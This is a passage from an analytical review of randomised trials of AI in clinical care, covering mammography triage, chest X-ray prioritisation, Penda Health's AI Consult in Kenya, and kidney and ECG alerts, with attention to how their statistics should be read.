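Recalls rose by 14.8% (interval 9.0% to 20.6%). The whole interval lies above the 5% margin the researchers had set, so the strategy failed on recalls, although it succeeded on detection. The published rates imply about 220 more recalls for 30 more cancers detected, compared with 83 more recalls for 76 more cancers in MASAI. The increase in recalls in Córdoba came from ordinary mammograms, where the AI strategy found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and raised the recall rate by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, detection and recalls stayed about the same, and the number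 of readings still fell by two thirds.

A programme that adopted the Spanish strategy would save about 180 readings for each additional woman it recalled. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how short of radiologists the programme is, because recalled women also need radiologists' time. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the researchers want studies of the legal and safety questions that unread images raise.

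### Changing the order instead of the reader

A routing rule can also change how soon a case is read without changing who reads it. In the British LungIMPACT trial, which covered chest X-rays from general practice, AI moved suspicious images to the front of the radiologists' queue on randomly chosen days. The AI was also available on the other days, so the trial isolated the effect of routing, unlike MASAI.

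*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 93,326 X-rays and found that prioritisation had almost no effect. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days with and without it, and the statistical interval included a reduction of about 7% at most. Lung cancer patients were diagnosed after a median of 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that could be due to chance, and the stage of their cancers did not differ.

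Moving an X-ray up the queue can save only the time it would have spent waiting there. If most of the 53 days pass while patients wait for a referral or a scanner, reading the X-ray a day sooner makes little difference. Similarly, a junior clinician who reaches a senior immediately saves little time if the patient then waits until morning for an intensive care bed.

### A senior for every patient or more readers for a few

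The supervision trials added senior time for all patients of a certain kind, while the mammography trials took readers away from most cases and kept them for the riskiest. A hypothetical example shows why the results can differ so much. Suppose juniors make 1,000 decisions, 40 of them wrong. A senior who reviews a decision corrects half of the wrong ones and makes 1% of the right ones wrong. A risk score flags 100 decisions, including 24 of the 40 wrong ones.

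| Decisions reviewed | Errors corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 20 | 9.6 | 10.4 |
| The 100 with the highest scores | 12 | 0.8 | 11.2 |
| The other 900 | 8 | 8.8 | −0.8 |

Reviewing a tenth of the decisions does slightly more good than reviewing them all, even before counting the senior clinician's time. The case for reviewing only some decisions is stronger when that time is limited. A trial in which a senior reviews every patient could therefore find very little benefit, even though consulting the same senior about some of those patients would be well worthwhile.

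The example depends on having a good score. Mammography has one because programmes have large archives of images with known outcomes and every case arrives in the same form. A ward has early warning scores and the junior's own doubt, and both miss patients. If the score had been no better than chance, the 100 decisions selected would have included four of the errors instead of 24, and the net gain would have been about one.

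A trial that finds no difference gives a hospital little reason to pay for more senior time, but it can support a programme's decision to use one fewer reader if the confidence interval is narrow enough. Finn and colleagues did not show that attendings can safely stay away from rounds, because their results are compatible with an error rate up to about 55% higher without the attending, far above MASAI's margin of 20%. The Pennsylvania results would meet that margin, since they are compatible with at most about 11% more deaths with the senior at home, but few intensive care units would accept a margin of 20% for deaths.

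Neither mammography trial varied the seniority of the readers. GEMINI came closer to rationing senior readers' time, as de Vries and colleagues sent selected mammograms to a panel of seniors. The centre already paired inexperienced readers with experienced ones for the first two readings. But the study had no randomised comparison group. A ward trial of the same idea would use a score to choose which of a junior's patients the senior must review that night, and compare their results with those of patients for whom the junior decides whether to call.

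## Trials of prompts that ask a clinician to reconsider

A prompt to reconsider takes up no senior clinician's time, because the clinician who made the decision also reviews it. It can therefore work where there is no senior to ask, as in the Kenyan clinics that use AI Consult. Randomised trials have followed patients after several kinds of prompt, with results ranging from fewer deaths to an increase in deaths at two American hospitals.

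### How AI Consult works

Penda Health, which runs the clinics, introduced the first version in February 2024. As with a telephone call to a senior, the clinical officer had to decide to ask for advice, then click a button in the electronic record, choose what to ask about and read the response. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians used this version in about 60% of visits and often did not act on correct advice.

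The version introduced in January 2025 runs in the background of every visit:

1. The clinician fills in the record as usual, including the patient's main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines.
2. Each time the clinician finishes one of these fields and moves on, the software sends the record so far, without the patient's identity, to GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI.
3. The software also sends instructions, which cover Kenyan guidelines, Penda's own procedures and examples of what deserves each level of alert.
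4. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
5. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell, which the clinician may open or ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.
6. The clinician changes the decision or keeps it. After a change, the software checks the record again.

Only red alerts interrupt the clinician. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives an example in which a clinician had diagnosed tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed anaemia. The software flagged the anaemia, and the clinician added it to the diagnosis.

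Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. It first ran the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also showed too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed the threshold for those alerts to avoid alert fatigue. Missing vital signs still trigger a red alert, so if the woman with pneumonia came to one of these clinics and nobody recorded her breathing rate, the clinician would have to acknowledge the gap. But the software uses only what someone has typed, so it cannot detect that she looks worse than her notes suggest.

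### The 2025 quality-improvement study

From late January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits. OpenAI paid for the study and employed some of the researchers.

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the software. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table covers the main period, which began on 1 March. Its error rates are calculated from the published reductions.

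| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

Treatment errors in more than half of visits is a surprisingly high rate. The UCSF CODEX commentary *AI-based clinical support in the real world* warns that the high starting rates and the unusual way of measuring errors may have inflated the gains. The physicians who rated the visits also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Agreement between pairs of them was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The raters did not know which group they were judging, so random disagreement of this kind would usually hide a real difference rather than create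 a false one.

A more serious concern is that the physicians judged the notes rather than the care itself. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the software and 490 without it. A clinician who had already asked about a symptom but recorded the answer only after a prompt would score better without having treated the patient differently.

### Getting clinicians to respond

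In the first month, clinicians often acknowledged red alerts and carried on. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, including in a comparison group where the software logged alerts without showing them. The share began at 35% to 40% in both groups, so showing the alerts made little difference at first.

Penda then began a campaign in which respected colleagues at each clinic explained the software and coached others. Managers told clinicians their own rate of unresolved alerts and how it compared with their peers'. Penda also asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because some had been writing them after the patient had collected the medicines. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed near 40% in the other group.

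The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month (interval −3% to 11%) and 13% in the main period. This suggests that a hospital that only installs a prompt may gain little. However, the intervals overlap, and Penda had also made the software faster and adjusted its alerts during the first month. Some clinicians may also have learned to write notes that cleared the alerts, because they were ranked by how many they left unresolved.

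The share of visits in which the software's first check was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group but did not fall in the comparison group. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning to avoid mistakes. Better note-writing could explain part of the drop.

The median visit took 16.4 minutes of the clinician's time with the software and 13.0 without it. For a clinician who sees 20 patients a day, that difference would add up to more than an hour.

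Patients in the two groups did about equally well. When Penda telephoned them eight days later, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the comparison group were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients gave an answer. Staff also reported two deaths. A young adult with chest pain died in the comparison group, where the software had produced several red alerts that the clinician was not shown. An infant with a low oxygen level died in the AI group. The software had recommended oxygen, but red alerts did not yet appear reliably and the clinician may never have seen them. The software detected the danger in both cases, but the patients might have died even if the clinicians had followed its advice.

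### The randomised trial

The trial by Agweyu and colleagues began four days after that study ended, in the same network of clinics. The Gates Foundation paid for it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the trial's design or analysis. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and analysed data from 9,347 patients. Penda offered no additional incentives to follow AI Consult's advice.

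Research assistants called patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Pairs of Kenyan family physicians, who did not know which patients had been seen with the software, then decided whether treatment had failed. Failure included a return visit for unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to hospital or emergency care, a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription and death.

| Outcome | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Adjusted odds ratio |
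|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.0% | 2.2% | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Hospital admission or death | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Correct antibiotic use in patients with fever | 46% | 42% | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure in adults | 5.5% | 4.7% | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |
| Young children assessed for malnutrition and referred to a nutritionist | 29% | 34% | 1.14 (0.61 to 2.13) |

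The panel also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. Clinical officers using the software more often recorded an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74, interval 1.28 to 2.36) and a comprehensive note (odds ratio 1.68, interval 1.24 to 2.27), and their treatment plans improved by about as much. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the long delays of the earlier study did not recur.

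The language model cost about 4 US cents per patient. Spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient with the software (interval 4 to 25 cents), probably because clinicians chose cheaper drugs. The saving exceeds the model's fee, but the comparison leaves out the cost of building the system and training staff. The researchers also chose this analysis after the trial.

### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

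In the raw totals, treatment failed for about 1.5 more patients per 1,000 with the software. After adjustment, the estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000, with an interval from 13 fewer to one more.

The software could help at every clinic and still look harmful in the combined results if more patients in the software group came from clinics that see serious illness. Similarly, senior clinicians' patients can have a higher death rate than juniors' patients because they are sicker to begin with.

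Differences between clinical officers may also contribute. The statistical model gives each officer their own underlying failure rate, so an officer with many patients and many failures affects the adjusted result less than the raw total. With only about 100 failures in each group, a few such officers could change which group has the higher total. The totals alone do not show whether clinics or officers mattered more.

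The adjusted estimate favoured the software at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average of them all. The researchers also lost contact with 61 patients in the software group and 29 in the other. At the usual failure rate, the 32 extra patients would include fewer than one failure, but patients who cannot be reached may have done worse than the rest.

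Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a "23% decrease in treatment failures", but the number of failures did not decrease. The 23% is the adjusted reduction in the odds of failure, and it was not statistically significant.

### What clinicians did with red alerts

The expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts, the advice that came with them and the clinicians' responses:

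| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Was the advice safe and appropriate? | Definitely 49.4%, mostly 42.4%, neutral 4.0%, somewhat unsafe or inappropriate 3.1%, unsafe and inappropriate 1.1% |
| Did the clinician follow it? | Fully 19.5%, partly 57.3%, not at all 23.2% |
| Was the clinician's response justified? | Yes 28.4%, no 71.6% |

The advice was therefore much better than clinicians' use of it. Clinicians ignored it in only 232 cases, so at least 484 of the 716 responses that the panel considered unjustified came from clinicians who had followed it fully or partly. In at least 289 of these, clinicians must have followed only part of the advice, for example by ordering a recommended test but keeping an unnecessary drug.

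The panel may have been too harsh on some clinicians, because it judged them from the record. A clinician might have known that the patient could not afford a test or that the pharmacy had run out of a drug. In Penda's survey, one clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything.

Red alerts are also frequent. At the 35% of visits seen at the end of the earlier study, 1,000 visits would produce at least 350. Even if the estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000 is right, there would be about 70 red alerts for each failure avoided, compared with about 11 prompts for each cancer in PRAIM. About 15 of the 350 would contain advice that the panel considered unsafe or inappropriate, which a clinician would have to recognise and reject.

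### Why better notes did not clearly help patients

Serious events are rare in primary care. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, also says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many patients have illnesses that get better without treatment. The trial had enough patients to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, and its confidence interval narrowly excludes a reduction that large.

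A realistic reduction would be much smaller. Suppose every failure follows a treatment error, all errors are equally dangerous, and the software prevents 13% of errors, as in the earlier study. Failures would then fall from 20 to about 17 per 1,000. Under the trial's assumptions about power and differences between clinicians, detecting this drop would take roughly 130,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, another of the researchers, gave Michigan Public a similar figure of 139,000. Failures are so rare that the trial could easily have missed a benefit, but their rarity is not evidence that there was one.

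Clinicians' partial use of the advice probably reduced any benefit too. In the earlier study, errors fell further once Penda pressed clinicians to respond to alerts, but the study found no clear difference in how patients felt. Nobody has shown that fuller use of the advice improves patients' health.

Agweyu and colleagues also suggest that Penda's care was already good. Penda audits its clinicians, and earlier fixed reminders and other improvements had raised their adherence to guidelines from about 40% to over 90%. Good care is hard to reconcile with treatment errors in 57% of visits, unless most of those errors were minor. If they were, preventing them would do little for patients at any clinic.

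Fourteen days may also be too short to see some benefits. Michigan Public describes a four-month-old boy whom Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, saw for a fever and stuffy nose. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Without the alert, she said, he "would have just gone home". If his cold had then cleared up within two weeks, a trial would have counted the visit as a success. However, clinicians with the software did not diagnose high blood pressure more often, and treating that condition brings benefits over years.

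Some of the comparison group may have learned from AI Consult before the trial began. Penda had about 100 clinical officers, so most of those in the trial had probably taken part in the earlier study. Half of the clinicians in that study had just used the software for 11 weeks. If those clinicians had formed lasting habits, the difference between the trial's groups would be smaller than the software's full effect. Officers in the two groups also worked in the same clinics and could share what they learned.

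The definition of failure could even make good care look worse. In the earlier study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate drugs later sought care outside Penda, compared with 7.9% of those who received an inappropriate one. Some patients may have wanted an antibiotic they did not need. If a clinician follows a prompt and refuses one, the patient may return with the same cough, and the trial could count that as a treatment failure.

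The simplest explanation is that the software improved the notes more than the care. Clinicians could copy its suggestions into the record, and the panel then judged the record. The trial found no clear improvement in the specific actions it measured, such as choosing the right antibiotic or referring a malnourished child. Those comparisons involved too few patients to rule out a real gain, but they are a reason not to treat a better written plan as proof of better treatment.

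GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one would probably give better advice, but that would not solve the problem of clinicians using only part of the advice.

### Kidney alerts: more deaths in two hospitals

Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested a simpler prompt on 6,030 patients in six American hospitals. Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, causes no symptoms of its own, and staff often fail to record it. The software detected it from a rise in creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys normally remove from the blood.

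For a random half of these patients, an alert appeared whenever someone who could order treatment opened the record, whether an intern, a senior doctor or a nurse practitioner. Once that person had agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis, the alert did not reappear for that person for 48 hours, but others could still see it. The typical patient had seven people who could order treatment. The alert offered a list of blood tests, urine tests and scans. Neither the alert nor the earlier staff training recommended a treatment.

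The alerts changed care slightly. Doctors ordered intravenous fluids within a day for 38.4% of patients with alerts and 34.8% of those without, and urine tests for 17.0% and 14.9%, respectively. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without had died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury (relative risk 1.02, confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13).

In the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 patients with alerts died (15.6%), compared with 33 without them (8.6%), a relative risk of 1.82 (interval 1.22 to 2.72). In the four teaching hospitals, the relative risk was 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06). The researchers had planned to compare hospitals, but they grouped them by teaching status only after seeing the results. The non-teaching hospitals had only 765 patients, and the measured changes in care did not seem to explain the deaths. Chance is therefore a real possibility, but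 the difference is too large to dismiss.

*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (2024), a review that pooled studies of kidney alerts, reports that Wilson and colleagues believed the harm was real and suggested unnecessary fluids as one possible cause. They had deliberately left fluids off the alert's list, but doctors ordered more anyway. An alert that identifies a problem but suggests no treatment may push clinicians to do something, whether or not it helps.

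The review concludes that kidney alerts are unlikely to reduce deaths by as much as 10% and are associated with more dialysis. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (2024) counts ten non-randomised studies, a weaker form of evidence, and seven of them had reported better outcomes for patients. Three earlier randomised trials were less favourable.

The group behind the 2021 trial then tested a more specific alert, for patients with kidney injury who were taking drugs that could make it worse (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023, *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*). Zoler (2022), in *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression*, reports that doctors stopped significantly more of these drugs and that one subgroup of patients did better. The alert clearly changed prescribing, but a benefit limited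 to one subgroup needs confirmation.

### ECG alerts: fewer deaths

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran a trial in Taiwan with 15,965 patients, reported in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*. Software used each patient's electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate the risk of death. For a random half of the patients, the physician could see a report and any warning that the risk was high. All 39 physicians were attendings, according to the trial's conference abstract, *Applying an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiographic System for Reducing Mortality* (Lin, Lin and Liu).

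Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group and 4.3% of the others had died (hazard ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.99). The benefit was mainly among patients with high-risk ECGs (hazard ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.90), who were about 10% of the total. If all the benefit came from them, the software prevented one death for about every 14 patients it flagged.

The result has some weaknesses. The interval for all patients only just excludes no effect. High-risk patients in the alert group received more intensive care, but the researchers do not know exactly how the alerts saved lives. Among high-risk patients, 0.2% in the alert group died of heart disease, compared with 2.4% in the comparison group. With roughly 800 high-risk patients in each group, that is about 18 fewer deaths. The overall difference implies about 56 fewer deaths from all causes, so most of the reduction must have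 come from causes other than heart disease. If intensive care beds were scarce, the alerts might also have shifted some from the comparison group to the alert group, which would exaggerate the benefit. Several of the researchers may profit from the software outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

No later trial has clearly confirmed the finding. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review published in August 2026, includes no other randomised trial that found fewer deaths as its main result. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (2025) reports a trial of software that looked for a weakly pumping heart in hospital patients. Physicians ordered a heart ultrasound for 17.1% of patients with the software and 17.3% without it, and death rates were also similar (4.3% and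 4.5%). The software had little chance of helping patients because it did not lead to more ultrasounds.

### What might separate the prompts that helped

| | Kidney alert | ECG alert | AI Consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who received it | Everyone who could order treatment | The attending physician | The clinical officer seeing the patient |
| Risk without the prompt | 20.9% died, needed dialysis or got worse within 14 days | 4.3% died within 90 days, with much higher risk among flagged patients | 2.0% had treatment failure within 14 days |
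| What it asked for | Tests and a recorded diagnosis | Attention to a patient at high risk of death | A specific change to the notes, tests or treatment |
| Main result | No overall benefit, more deaths in two hospitals | Fewer deaths | Better notes, no clear benefit to patients |

An alert's effect may depend on who receives it. The ECG warning went to a physician with the authority to move the patient to intensive care, while the kidney alert went to a whole team, each of whom could assume that a colleague would deal with it. But AI Consult also went to the one person in charge of the patient, who often acted on only part of the advice.

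A prompt has more room to help when patients are at high risk, but the patients in the kidney trial were at very high risk and did not benefit overall. The prompt also has to lead to an action that works. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* (2025), a review, describes a trial of software that recognised heart attacks on ECGs. The time from a patient's arrival to the opening of the blocked artery fell from 96 to 82 minutes. Doctors already knew how to treat a heart attack, and the alert let them start sooner. The ECG mortality trial fits this pattern less well, since its warning did not prescribe a particular treatment.

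The trials also differ in how much the prompt added to what clinicians knew. The kidney alert drew attention to a blood result that was already in the record. The ECG software estimated a risk that a physician could not easily see in the tracing. AI Consult mostly applied medical knowledge to the clinician's notes, so it can help when the clinician has overlooked something, but not when the notes omit the relevant information.

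These trials differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered. A direct test would give similar clinicians different prompts about the same kind of patient. For the woman with pneumonia, one prompt might include only the rise in her breathing rate from 18 to 24. Another might instruct the junior doctor to measure it again within 15 minutes and ring the senior if it is still 24. The second prompt specifies an action, but it also uses the senior's time, which a prompt to reconsider normally saves.
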